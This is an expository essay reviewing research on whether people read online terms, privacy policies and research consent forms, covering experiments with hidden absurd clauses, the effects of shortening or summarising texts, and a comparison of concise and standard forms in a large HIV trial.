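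Parfenova, Niftulaeva and Carr (2024) reanalysed data from 1,283 participants in communication studies. They spent an average of 35.4 seconds on the consent form, enough time to read about 140 words. The typical participant probably spent less, because a few people who leave the page open can raise the average. The forms were also hard to read, with an average reading grade of 13.5, which is college level and about two grades above the average for clinical trial forms.

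Parfenova and colleagues found that the length of a form did not predict how long people spent on it, which is stronger evidence that people weren't reading than the average time is. At a normal reading speed, an extra 500 words would keep people on the page for about two more minutes. The extra words would make no difference if people were looking for the button. People also spent no more or less time on forms that were easier to read. The researchers did not assign forms at random, so the participants in studies with long forms may have differed from the others, but it would be an unlikely coincidence for those differences to cancel out the effect of reading a longer text.

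### Agreeing out of habit

Someone who leaves a licence after six seconds may have decided that it isn't worth reading, or may have clicked out of habit without deciding anything. To distinguish the two, researchers can vary how a request looks without changing its substance.

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog, which differed in wording and presentation. Polite wording made people less likely to agree, although earlier research in social psychology had suggested the opposite. Button labels that presented the decision as voluntary also made people less likely to agree. People accepted a dialog more readily the more it resembled a licence agreement.

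Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that licence agreements have trained people to expect a box that blocks their way until they accept, so they click automatically when a dialog looks like one. A polite question looks unfamiliar enough to make them stop and decide. They thought politeness had a small positive effect, but that this unfamiliarity outweighed it. To tell considered responses from automatic ones, they looked at how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help. Sauro quotes their finding that more than half of users took less than eight seconds, which was too short to read the whole notice.

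Because the experiment changed only the dialog, it is good evidence that presentation affects acceptance, but weaker evidence that people accept out of habit. A label that presents the decision as voluntary also tells the user that she can refuse and still use the program. If she believes that a licence-style box will shut her out unless she accepts, it makes sense for her to accept that box and refuse one that presents the decision as voluntary. She could reason this way and still answer quickly, since it takes little time to work out that refusing a licence means doing without the software.

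Cookie notices have since given people far more practice at responding to requests for consent. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) measured how long visitors to a website took to respond to different designs. Among those who responded within three minutes, the median was four or five seconds for notices with at most two choices. Four seconds is enough to read about 16 words. The median was seven or eight seconds for notices that let people choose between categories of cookie or individual companies, but people may have spent the extra few seconds finding the right boxes to tick.

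Medians are a better guide to such data than averages. In this study, the averages ranged from 6.5 to 21 seconds, sometimes three times the median or more, because some people left the notice on the screen for a long time before they responded.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment on whether manipulative designs push people into accepting cookies. Most participants agreed to every request, apparently by default. One explanation it offers is that daily practice has conditioned people to agree, and that this habit outweighed any effect of the designs. Böhme and Köpsell had proposed something similar 15 years earlier. But the habit is again inferred from the clicks, and participants in an experiment also have little to lose by accepting a cookie.

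### Reasons and understanding

The timings are compatible with several other reasons for not reading. For example, a shopper may have read the licence when she bought an earlier version, but a record that covers only January 2007 would count her as a non-reader. Bakos and colleagues checked for this by comparing products that people tend to buy repeatedly, such as Microsoft Office, with products they usually buy once, such as test-preparation software. Shoppers opened the licence about equally often for both kinds, so earlier reading probably explains little of the non-reading.

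Some people may save or print the text and read it later, and Marotta-Wurgler points out that the browsing records can't detect this. The short viewing times could therefore be misleading, but the main result can't change much, because a person normally has to open a licence before printing it. Even if all 55 people who opened one had printed it and read it later, the share of readers would still be 0.05%.

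Understanding is harder to infer from a log. Bergram and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 183 people, recording who opened the terms of a messaging service and then asking everyone ten questions about them. Each question had five possible answers, so a person who guessed every time would get two right on average. The median score was 7 among people who had opened the full text or the highlights, and 3 among people who had opened neither.

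In the same experiment, some participants saw an ordinary link to the terms, while others had to say how much they wanted to know, as in the IKEA app. More people opened the text when they had to choose, but the average score of the whole group did not improve. Bergram and colleagues suggest that the additional readers were less interested in the terms and read them superficially. If so, part of the gap between 7 and 3 exists because people who open the terms without a prompt are more interested in them, rather than because opening the text leads to understanding.

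## Experiments with absurd clauses hidden in the text

Browsing logs can't show whether a person took in the text on her screen, so some researchers test this by hiding a clause that they expect nobody to knowingly accept. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many people noticed the clause. If 93% accept the terms, it could be that 7% noticed the clause and refused while everyone else missed it, or that everyone noticed it and 93% took it for a joke. An experiment therefore needs separate evidence of noticing, such as what people say afterwards, how long they spent on the page or whether they can recall the clause. Experiments on approving actions need such evidence too, for example when a researcher shows software testers a dangerous command and counts how many let it run.

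### The NameDrop study

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. As Naked Security's *Users sign away their firstborns on fake social network* recounts, the students came from a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States. They believed that their university was working with NameDrop and that they had to sign up to help evaluate the site before its launch. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch adapted NameDrop's privacy policy (7,977 words) and terms of service (4,316 words) from LinkedIn's.

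Researchers hid two clauses in NameDrop's terms. One allowed the company to share any user's data with third parties, including the National Security Agency, a US electronic intelligence agency. The clause warned that this could affect the user's chances of getting a job, a bank loan or a university place. Under the other clause, users agreed to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company, in addition to any payment. Users without children would be bound by it until 2050.

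A "quick join" option let students accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 399 of them (74%) used it. The other 144 spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy. The terms, which contained both hidden clauses, had no such option, so all 543 students saw them and spent an average of 51 seconds there. Consumerist's *Study* (2016) wrongly reports that the 399 quick-join users skipped all the fine print.

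Someone reading 238 words a minute can get through about 290 words, or 4% of the policy, in 73 seconds, and about 200 words, or 5% of the terms, in 51 seconds. A few students who stayed much longer raised these average times. The median was 14 seconds for each document, enough for about 55 words, or roughly 1% of either text. The Fiscal Times' *Did You Just Give Away Your Firstborn Child?* quotes Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's view that spending 14 seconds is "akin to not reading the policies at all".

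Almost everyone accepted, 97% for the policy and 93% for the terms. The students then answered an open-ended question about any concerns. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), nine students mentioned the child clause and 11 mentioned data sharing, but only one named the NSA. The widely quoted result that 98% missed the clauses is based on these answers, so strictly it means that 98% didn't mention them.

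Students who declined the policy had spent 30 seconds longer reading it than those who accepted, and those who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer. If 7% declined the terms and the overall average reading time was 51 seconds, the decliners must have averaged about 135 seconds and everyone else about 45. Even 135 seconds is only enough to read 12% of the terms. Reading may have put these students off, or cautious people may both read more and refuse more. We can't distinguish these explanations from this experiment because the students chose how long to read.

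About 38 students declined the terms, but at most 20 mentioned either of the hidden clauses. So at least 18 declined for some other reason, or saw a clause and didn't mention it.

### The same test on people over 50

*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment on 500 Americans aged 50 to 86, recruited from a paid survey panel in June 2017. Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to say in surveys that they read privacy policies, and *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* also found that older people read more, so one might have expected this group to take more care.

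The documents were nearly the same, at 7,727 words for the policy and 4,741 for the terms, but the hidden clauses were different. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch moved the data-sharing clause into the privacy policy and added another that let NameDrop turn on the camera or microphone of a user's device at any time. In the terms, they replaced the child clause with one that required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Users who could not spare a kidney would owe a substitute, such as a hand or an eyeball.

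| | 543 students | 500 adults aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Time on the policy, among those who opened it | mean 73 s, median 14 s | mean 70 s, median 24 s |
| Time on the terms | mean 51 s, median 14 s | mean 81 s, median 32 s |
| Accepted the policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |
| Mentioned the child or organ clause | 9 (1.7%) | 4 (0.8%) |

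The older adults skipped the policy about as often as the students did. Their median time on the terms was 32 seconds, more than twice the students' median, but that is only enough time to read about 125 words, or under 3% of the text. Some of the extra time may reflect slower reading, since reading speed falls after 60.

The older group refused much more often. Of the 112 who opened the privacy policy, 43 (38%) rejected it, compared with about 11% of the students who opened theirs. Another 83 of the 500 rejected the terms. Participants' answers about their concerns don't suggest that the hidden clauses led to these refusals. Only four people mentioned the organ clause, so at least 79 of the 83 who rejected the terms gave no sign of having seen it. One person mentioned the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch acknowledge that a professional networking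 site may not have been very relevant to this age group, and people who don't want to join can refuse without reading anything.

Students who declined had spent longer reading than those who accepted, but among older adults the two groups did not differ significantly in time spent on either document. The student result is therefore weak evidence that reading makes people refuse.

The older adults differed from the students in more than age, since they were paid panel members rather than students in a class, and 74% of them were women. The counts for the privacy policy should be taken out of the 112 people who opened it, because the other 388 of the 500 had no chance to notice its clauses. One of those 112 people (0.9%) mentioned the camera clause, which is close to the 0.8% who mentioned the organ clause in the terms.

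### A harmless sentence in a consent form

In three studies, Douglas, McGorray and Ewell inserted a harmless phrase, "some researchers wear yellow pants", into the consent forms for in-person experiments and later tested whether participants recalled the colour. Participants had no reason to object to the phrase, so the researchers did not have to guess whether someone who stayed silent had missed it or had decided to put up with it.

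In the first study, most participants had not read the form thoroughly. In the second, Douglas and colleagues varied which section contained the sentence. People were more likely to read the first two sections, on the procedure and the risks, than the later ones on benefits and confidentiality. Even when the sentence was in an early section, fewer than 70% recalled the colour. The position of NameDrop's organ clause probably mattered too. The clause was in section 3.3, under "Payment", and a person who started at the top and stopped after half a minute would not have reached it.

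The third study found that people who read the form alone recalled less of it than people who read it with a researcher in the room. An audience probably makes people read more carefully, or at least makes it awkward to sign quickly. *Using Multiple, Shorter Pages Does Not Improve Poor Consent Form Reading Rates* (Biery and Knepp, 2022) similarly found that college students noticed the experimental manipulation more often in the laboratory than online, although few read the form in either setting.

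The difference doesn't seem to come from the screen itself. *Uninformed Consent?* (2018) reports three experiments on 348 undergraduates, who repeatedly failed to read the consent forms. Delivery method had a small effect, which favoured electronic forms. The explanations the paper discusses include apathy and a wish to save time.

Memory tests can also misjudge who read a document. Someone may read a clause about yellow pants and forget it, or guess yellow without remembering anything. Recognition questions, which ask whether a given item was in the document, are especially easy to get right by accident. In *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, only some participants received a consent form that mentioned an open data policy. All participants then rated how sure they were of having seen one, on a scale where 3 meant unsure. The average was 3.46 among people whose form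 included the policy and 3.23 among people whose form did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. About 34% of the people who had not been shown the policy said they had seen it. If the researchers had questioned only people who had been shown the policy, they might have mistaken such false memories for evidence of reading.

### Stunts by companies

Companies have hidden absurd clauses in real agreements, usually for publicity. KQED's *Companies are sneaking soul sales and zombies into user agreements for fun* describes several examples from Britain. On April Fool's Day in 2010, the video game retailer GameStation added a clause that gave it an option on customers' souls. A few years later, six people in London ticked a box that assigned their first-born child to a company "for the duration of eternity" in exchange for Wi-Fi. The article also describes a 2017 case in which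 22,000 people signed up for free Wi-Fi under terms that required 1,000 hours of community service, including cleaning toilets.

These stories are anecdotal. The London total doesn't show how many people saw the page and left without accepting, and GameStation had already ticked the box, so its customers accepted by doing nothing. None of the three counts distinguishes people who missed the clause from people who read it and took it as a joke.

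According to a popular story, the software company PC Pitstop hid a cash prize in a licence and waited about four months for the first claim. This is a better test than a clause about the reader's soul, because a prize gives anyone who notices it a reason to respond, unless she thinks it is a trick. A lack of responses is therefore stronger evidence that people didn't read the licence, although a single corporate anecdote can't supply a reliable rate.

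### Whether people noticed and did not care

A person who knows some law can notice a clause about giving up a child and still accept it with a clear conscience. The company behind the London Wi-Fi clause said that selling children for free services is contrary to public policy and that a court would be unlikely to enforce the term. A few of the NameDrop students may have reasoned this way. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, which discusses the 2016 working paper, reports that all nine students who objected to the child clause signed up anyway. The abstract of the paper's later, published version gives a 93% acceptance rate for the terms, which is inconsistent with everyone having signed up, so it isn't clear how many of the nine accepted.

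Acceptance rates can't settle how common this was. The written answers are more useful, but they could miss anyone who saw the clause and didn't think it worth mentioning. There probably weren't many such people among the older adults, who were willing to complain about other things. When asked for concerns, 146 of the 500 expressed some, including 39 who complained that the documents were too long and 16 who found them too complex. People who wrote about the length of a contract would probably have mentioned the part about surgery if they had seen it. Misclassified answers probably don't explain the result either, because two coders who checked 100 people's responses agreed at least 98% of the time.

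The timings are even better evidence, because they don't depend on what people chose to report. An average reader would need 32 seconds to read the organ clause, which is about 127 words long. The median participant spent that long on the entire terms of service, so they could have read and dismissed the clause only by going straight to section 3.3 and reading almost nothing else.

The time people spent on the terms also puts a rough limit on how many noticed the clauses and kept quiet. Among the students, 86% spent less than a minute, which is too short to read more than about 6% of the terms. Even if every student who stayed longer saw the child clause and said nothing, about 86% would still have missed it, apart from a few who happened to look at the right paragraph. Under the same assumption, about 72% of the older adults missed the organ clause. This assumption is generous, because even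 the 37 older adults who spent five minutes or more may have read only a quarter of the terms, and some had probably just left the page open. The share of students who missed the clause is therefore likely to be between 86% and 98%, and I expect it is nearer the top of that range.

The ordinary-sounding clauses help address the suspicion that people treated the whole thing as a joke. Nobody would laugh off a term that lets an app record through the camera or share data with lenders and employers. But people might read such a term and assume that every website has one. Some of the 43 older adults who raised general worries about privacy or data may have been reacting to these clauses, but hardly anyone mentioned the specific terms, whether absurd or believable. People might have ignored the kidney clause because it amused them and the camera clause because they were resigned to it, but not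 reading explains why they mentioned neither.

The results also may not apply outside a university study. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch acknowledge that participants knew they were in an academic study and may have trusted the university enough to accept the documents without scrutiny. The older adults had also read, or at least agreed to, a university-approved consent form before they saw NameDrop, and were told in the instructions that their accounts could be deleted after the review. All of this made the decision feel safe. Such trust gives people a reason to skip the text, so it doesn't suggest that they read the clauses and accepted them. But people might read more when nobody is vouching for the site.

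Evidence from outside universities suggests that other people also spend little time on terms. The median person installing software spent six seconds on the licence screen, less than half the students' median for the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch add that people rely on trust in ordinary life too, for instance when a friend recommends a service. The high acceptance rates are harder to generalise, because signing up was part of the task participants had agreed to do, whereas someone who came across the same site on their own could leave.

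The students' explanations also suggest indifference to the documents rather than to the clauses. UConn Today reports that one student told the researchers that not reading felt like "a cultural norm". Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner also titled *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, quotes another who wanted to sign up as quickly as possible because friends were already using the network. He compares privacy policies to homework, which people don't go online to do. Students who felt more overloaded by information were also less likely to read the terms. We don't know from this evidence what the students would have done if someone had read the child clause aloud to them.

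Researchers could check what people know before asking them to agree. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that did this. All six groups received the same full privacy policy and took a quiz on it. In one arrangement, people who scored below 80% could still accept or decline, which gave a measure of consent without demonstrated understanding. In another, people who were still below 80% after their final attempt could not consent. Some groups also received help, such as explanations in simpler language or slides that each stayed on the screen for at least five seconds.

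Quizzing each participant lets a researcher look separately at the choices of people who knew the terms. If they accept as readily as everyone else, many people probably don't mind what the policy contains. If they decline more often, ignorance was probably keeping the acceptance rate up. However, people who pass a quiz on a privacy policy may have been warier from the start. Comparing whole groups that were randomly assigned different kinds of help avoids that problem.

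## Does a shorter text get read?

When Plaut and Bartlett (2011), in *Blind Consent?*, asked students why they didn't read online agreements, the most common answer was that the agreements are too long. Shortening them could help in two ways. If people can see or guess how long a text is, more of them may start reading a short one. Those who start can also read a larger share of a short text in the time they are willing to spend. This second effect would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour.

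### What a fixed stay covers

Parfenova and colleagues' participants spent an average of about 35 seconds on a consent form. If people spent that long on any text, they could read about 140 words, which is 28% of a 500-word text and about 3% of a 5,000-word one.

People may spend even less than 35 seconds on the text. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* reports a 2026 experiment in which a comparison group of 46 parents saw the plain text of a privacy policy for a children's learning app. They had to scroll to the end before continuing, but their median time was 10 seconds, and half of them took between 7 and 12. In 10 seconds, an average reader would cover about 40 of the policy's roughly 1,200 words, or about 3%.

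| Length of text | Share covered in 10 seconds | Share covered in 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 80% | 100% |
| 500 words | 8% | 28% |
| 5,000 words | 0.8% | 3% |

Unless an agreement is very short, a visitor who spends 35 seconds on it reads 140 words, whatever its length. Cutting it from 5,000 words to 500 therefore tells her more only if those 140 words cover more of what matters. Modest cuts achieve very little. If a company halved a 5,000-word agreement, she would still miss 94% of it.

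If a shorter text also gets more people to start reading, the share read rises further. Suppose that 10% of people start a text they can see is 5,000 words long, 20% start one of 500 words, and those who start either text read for 35 seconds, or about 140 words. The average share read, across everyone shown the text, then rises from 0.28% to 5.6%. Only a factor of two in this twentyfold increase comes from a change in behavior, because the other factor of ten comes from dividing the same 140 words by a smaller total.

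### A licence against a summary of it

For their second study, Plaut and Bartlett recruited 257 undergraduates at a large public university in the southeastern United States and told them they were testing a new music website. The students registered with a name, email address and password, and then saw the site's terms of use. Plaut and Bartlett randomly assigned each student either a full licence in a small scrolling window, almost identical in content to the one for Apple's iTunes, or a bullet-point summary of the licence's main provisions with a link to the full text.

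Each student had also seen one of six notes on the sign-up page. The standard note asked students to read the terms carefully. The other five each added a claim meant to change students' beliefs about the agreement: that over 80% of users read it carefully, that it set out their legal rights, that it was "not the usual yada, yada", that they could modify it, or that Google owned the site. The two lengths and six notes made 12 groups. Plaut and Bartlett excluded 17 students, most of whom had guessed the study's purpose or registered with false details, and analysed the other 240.

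| Note on the sign-up page | Mean time on licence | Mean time on summary | Quiz score, licence | Quiz score, summary | Refusals, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.4 s | 44.8 s | 57.1% | 65.6% | 1 |
| Most users read the terms | 56.6 s | 51.9 s | 58.0% | 71.2% | 6 |
| The terms set out your rights | 60.4 s | 50.8 s | 53.1% | 69.7% | 2 |
| The terms are unusual | 101.2 s | 64.2 s | 57.3% | 68.1% | 3 |
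| You can modify the terms | 66.4 s | 51.1 s | 60.0% | 65.9% | 0 |
| Google owns the site | 26.7 s | 63.0 s | 57.1% | 73.3% | 1 |
| All notes | 58.7 s | 54.9 s | 57.2% | 69.3% | 13 |

Across all six notes, students spent about as long on the summary as on the licence, as we'd expect if people spend a fixed time on an agreement whatever its length. But this average combines two opposite effects. With the standard note, students spent longer on the summary. The means differ by only nine seconds, but a few slow readers raised the mean for the licence. Plaut and Bartlett's regression gives those readers less weight by using the logarithm of time, and it implies that a typical student spent nearly three times as long on the summary. Many students probably gave up on the licence when they saw the scrolling window, whereas the summary looked short enough to try. The effect was mostly among students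 who said they didn't usually read such agreements.

When the note gave students a reason to read, the summary instead reduced the time they spent reading. Those who expected unusual terms, for example, spent 101 seconds on the licence but only 64 on the summary, presumably because they finished it. Each group had only 17 to 27 students, so the individual averages are imprecise.

The quiz had 14 questions, and a student who guessed every answer would score about 43% on average. If students either knew an answer or guessed, those who saw the licence knew about 25% of the answers and those who saw the summary knew about 46%. The students who expected unusual terms spent 66 seconds longer on the licence than the standard group, enough to read about 260 more words, but scored almost exactly the same. They may not have reached the parts that the quiz covered, or may not have understood them. The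 comparison may overstate the summary's benefit, because Plaut and Bartlett chose both what to summarise and what to ask.

Thirteen students refused the terms, and all thirteen said they had read them. Ten of them had seen the summary, which had a refusal rate of 7.8%, compared with 2.7% for the licence. This difference was not statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.09) but was just significant once Plaut and Bartlett controlled for the students' characteristics (p = 0.048). Because so few students refused, the difference is only weak evidence that a summary makes people more selective. Students who refused did tell interviewers that they objected to particular terms, especially those on sharing private information.

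None of the 38 students who could modify the terms for a fee refused them. Nine modified them, and five of those nine stopped the site from sharing their data. These results fit the idea that people read more when they can act on what they find. Plaut and Bartlett say in their discussion that about half the students modified the terms, which doesn't match the nine in their results.

Plaut and Bartlett don't report how many students followed the link from the summary to the full licence, so their results don't show whether the summary led students to read the licence or replaced it.

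### Changing the length alone

The summary was also easier to read than the licence and looked less like one, so Plaut and Bartlett's results reflect several changes at once. Rettig and Blom, in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, came closer to changing only the length. In November 2018 they tested 4,026 members of a survey panel drawn at random from the German population. Each person saw a text of between 58 and 347 words above a question about whether Germany should leave the European Union. The text told people to click on the survey's logo, which normally did nothing, instead of answering the question. In the three longer versions, this instruction came just before the final sentence.

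The share of people who clicked on the logo fell from 79.4% for the shortest text to 64.9%, 57.5% and 41.1% as the text got longer. Rettig and Blom found no evidence that longer texts put off some groups, such as older or less educated people, more than others.

The gradual decline suggests that people have different limits on how long they will read. If everyone stopped after 140 words, nearly everyone would find the instruction in the shortest text and nobody would find it in the longest. If limits vary, the share who finish a text is the share willing to read for as long as it takes. A 347-word text takes about 87 seconds, which suggests that around 40% of the panel were willing to read for that long.

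The timings support this. People who found the instruction took longer as the text grew, while those who missed it left after about the same time whatever the length. A fixed stay therefore describes only the people who skip. This may explain why Parfenova and colleagues' participants didn't spend more time on longer consent forms. If almost everyone is skipping, extra words make no difference to the average time. In the German panel, where many people were reading, the average rose from 34 seconds to 86.

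People still read more words when the text was longer. If everyone who clicked on the logo read the whole text and nobody else read any of it, the average person read 46 words of the shortest version and 143 of the longest. Shortening a text makes people more likely to know all of it, but they don't necessarily read more.

These rates probably overstate how often people read contracts, because panel members have agreed to answer questions and the text above a question looks necessary for answering it. But some people who failed the test may have seen the instruction and chosen to answer the question anyway.

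### Whether the text is on the screen

Rettig and Blom showed readers every version directly. Websites often put their terms behind a link, where even a short text is hidden until someone clicks. *Bolder is Better* (Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, 2021) tested how much this matters with 2,274 members of a German online panel, who thought they were giving feedback on a new fitness app. The app's privacy notice was only 54 or 55 words long. Some people could open it through a link, some saw it on its own screen, and others saw it in four pieces at the bottom of screens about the app's features. A control group saw no notice.

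Only 16 of the 652 people with a link (2.5%) clicked it. Everyone then answered eight questions about what the app did with personal data. Ebert and colleagues used the control group's score to allow for guessing. People who saw the notice on its own screen got 2.24 more questions right than the control group, those who saw it in pieces got 1.10 more, and those with a link got 0.09 more.

When the notice had its own screen, people spent an average of 7.8 seconds on it if it described harmless practices and 11.2 seconds if it described intrusive ones. The parents spent about as long on their 1,200-word policy, but an average reader needs only 14 seconds for the whole notice, so people had time to read between 57% and 81% of it. When the notice was split into pieces, they spent a total of two or three seconds on it.

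People who saw the intrusive practices on a separate screen were also less willing to use the app than the control group, by about one point on a six-point scale. Those who had only a link were as willing as those who had no notice. Ebert and colleagues excluded 442 people who finished too quickly or failed an attention check, so the general public would probably read less than these results suggest.

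Longer texts also get more attention when they are already on the screen than when they are behind a link. Ebert and colleagues report figures from an earlier experiment, apparently Steinfeld's eye-tracking study of privacy policies. People who saw a 451-word policy by default spent about a minute on it, enough to read roughly half. When the policy was behind a link, 20.3% of people opened it.

A much larger study for the European Commission, *Study on consumers' attitudes towards Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (Elshout, Elsen and colleagues, 2016), combined default display with changes in length. It tested specially built online stores on 1,000 people in each of 12 European countries. When opening the terms was optional, 9.4% of shoppers did so. When shoppers had to scroll through the terms to continue, 77.9% said they had at least scanned them. The first figure counts clicks but the second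 is self-reported, so the real difference is probably smaller.

Among shoppers who had to scroll, 26.5% said they had read all the terms when these were extremely short and simple, compared with 10.5% when they were long and complex, according to the European Commission. Some increase is inevitable, because people who spend a fixed time reading are more likely to finish a short text. Elshout and colleagues also tested shoppers' understanding and found that it was slightly better among those who saw the shorter, simpler terms.

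The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports an experiment for the UK government that separates the benefit of shortening the terms from the benefit of putting them on the screen. The team showed 1,812 people the checkout page of a shop selling a T-shirt, then asked them eight questions about the terms. People who had only a link to the terms answered 3.4 questions correctly on average, compared with 4.3 for those who saw the full terms in a scrolling box and 4.6 for those who saw a summary of four key terms with a link to the rest.

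About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from putting the terms on the page without shortening them. This result probably overstates how well a scrolling box works in a real shop. The participants knew they would face questions and earned about 10 pence for each correct answer, so they had an unusually good reason to read whatever they were shown.

### Wording, layout and a reason to read

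Some attempts to make a text easier to read have had no detectable effect on understanding. Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, gave 48 students the same privacy policy of about 2,000 words as continuous text, in collapsible sections, or in collapsible sections with one-sentence previews. Eye-tracking showed that the layout affected which parts the students looked at and in what order. But it did not significantly change how many questions they answered correctly, although a study this small could miss a modest effect.

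A larger experiment by Ben-Shahar and Chilton in 2016 also found no benefit. Wulf and Seizov (2022) describe it in *How to improve consumers' understanding of online legal information*. In the experiment, 1,484 Americans answered questions about their sexual practices for a supposed dating app. Ben-Shahar and Chilton tried six recommended ways of improving the privacy notice, alone and in combination, and none significantly increased reading time or understanding. People spent very little time on any version, so clearer wording had little chance to help.

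Wulf and Seizov suspected that such experiments fail because participants have no reason to read. They asked 835 UK residents to imagine buying personalised drinking glasses as a birthday present. Half went through the ordering process and then saw the shop's terms. The other half learned that the glasses had arrived too late, that they might be able to claim compensation, and that they would have to answer questions about the terms. People in each half saw one of four versions: a dense text, a plainly worded text, a single page with icons and very few words, or that page followed by the plain text.

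| Version of the terms | Median time, ordering | Median time, dispute | Correct answers out of 3, ordering | Correct answers out of 3, dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense text | 39 s | 119 s | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Plain text | 36 s | 79 s | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| One page with icons | 28 s | 37 s | 1.59 | 2.23 |
| Icons, then plain text | 53 s | 91 s | 1.80 | 2.22 |

People who were only placing an order spent about 35 to 40 seconds on either text, close to the fixed time assumed earlier. The median time on the dense text tripled when there was a dispute. How long people spend on a document therefore depends on what they expect to gain from it, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But being told to expect questions may explain part of the increase, because Wulf and Seizov introduced this together with the dispute.

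The page with icons did well in both situations. People who saw it while ordering learned nearly as much as those who studied the dense text during a dispute, in less than a quarter of the time. The icon page differed from the dense text in length, wording and design, so we can't say which change mattered most. Length probably explains much of the difference, because a 28-second stay is long enough to take in most of a page with very few words.

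Some of the apparent disagreement among the experiments comes from differences in how they changed and presented the text. Studies tend to find better understanding when they cut the text to a length people can finish in the time they usually spend on the page, and show it directly on the screen. When studies only rearrange or reword a 2,000-word text, people still don't have time to read most of it. If the text is behind a link, its length hardly matters unless people know before they click that it is short.

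### What a summary leaves out

A summary also affects which terms people learn. In the Behavioural Insights Team's T-shirt experiment, people who saw a summary scored about 81% higher than the link-only group on questions about the four terms it contained. On questions about the other terms, people who saw a question-and-answer summary scored only 7.7% higher than the link-only group, while those who saw the full terms in a scrolling box scored 14.8% higher.

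In the T-shirt experiment, the summaries did not significantly change how many people opened the full terms. This suggests that the summary in Plaut and Bartlett's study probably didn't lead many students to read the licence, a question the study left open. The T-shirt summaries didn't put people off the full terms either, but few would have read them anyway. Someone who reads only the summary depends on whoever wrote it to choose the right four terms, and a seller has an obvious reason to leave out the renewal charge.

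## Do shorter medical consent forms improve understanding?

A patient deciding whether to join a drug trial has more at stake than someone buying software, and she is free to refuse. This makes medical research the best available comparison for other documents with serious consequences. Staff usually explain the form, and researchers often test what the patient understood, neither of which happens with a website's terms. The explanation helps the patient but complicates the evidence, because she can learn from the staff what she didn't read in the form.

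### What trial participants understand

Even with this help, many people misunderstand the trial they have joined. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of trial participants or of parents who had consented for a child. About 76% understood that they could leave the trial at any time. About 67% understood the risks, but only 55% could name one. Only 52% understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. This last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 63%.

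Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, or that researchers may have put too little effort into explaining them. They also accept that their analysis may have missed a real improvement. A 2024 update can't resolve the question because PLOS One retracted it, citing concerns about manipulation of the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025).

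Measured understanding also depends on the test. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, people who had to answer in their own words did worse on several topics than people who chose from a list. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found only three tests with high-quality evidence that they measure understanding reliably. The most widely used questionnaire was not among them. Scores of 80% in one trial and 70% in another may therefore differ because the trials asked different questions. Comparisons within a randomised trial are safer because everyone answers the same questions.

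### The START trial

The largest experiment on consent forms took place within START, an international trial that compared starting HIV drugs immediately with waiting. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) tested a standard form of 5,927 words against a concise one of 1,821. The standard form would take an average reader about 25 minutes and the concise one less than eight. To shorten the form, Grady and colleagues simplified sentences, removed repetition and put some information into tables and bullet points. They cut the section on risks from 616 words to 211.

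The researchers randomly assigned the forms to clinics rather than to individual patients, a method called cluster randomisation. A nurse who used both forms might tell a patient with the concise form something she remembered from the standard one, and giving each clinic a single form prevents this. Each form went to 77 clinics, for a total of 154 clinics in 21 countries. Of the people who signed, 4,229 (95%) completed a questionnaire afterwards.

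Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other and hear the same explanations, so in a cluster-randomised trial each extra patient adds less information than an unrelated person would. Judging by the width of the published confidence interval, the 4,229 people in Grady and colleagues' trial provide about as much information as 1,200 individually randomised people would have.

The main question asked how the researchers would decide whether a participant started treatment early or later. In the standard group, 82.0% chose the right answer, "a random method like flipping a coin", compared with 80.2% in the concise group.

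A small difference like this doesn't establish that the two forms work equally well, because a trial can easily miss a real difference. Grady and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority design, deciding in advance to count the concise form as no worse if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 7.5 percentage points. After they adjusted for differences between clinics, their best estimate was that the concise form did 0.75 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better. The concise form met the criterion because the whole interval is well within the 7.5-point limit. It did slightly better in the adjusted estimate but worse in the raw percentages, probably because a few very large clinics dominate the raw percentages; one clinic enrolled 326 people, while others enrolled only one.

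Based on the same interval, removing more than two thirds of the words probably didn't raise the share of patients who understood randomisation by more than about five percentage points. The median score on all 16 comprehension questions was 13 in both groups. That result is less precise, since its confidence interval allows a difference of up to 1.7 questions in either direction.

Fewer patients found the concise form too long (10.7%, compared with 19.2% for the longer form) or too detailed (10.9%, compared with 18.3%). In both groups, 98.9% were satisfied with how they had learned about the trial, which left little room for improvement. The case for the concise form is that it takes less of patients' time and annoys fewer of them, without measurably reducing what they understand.

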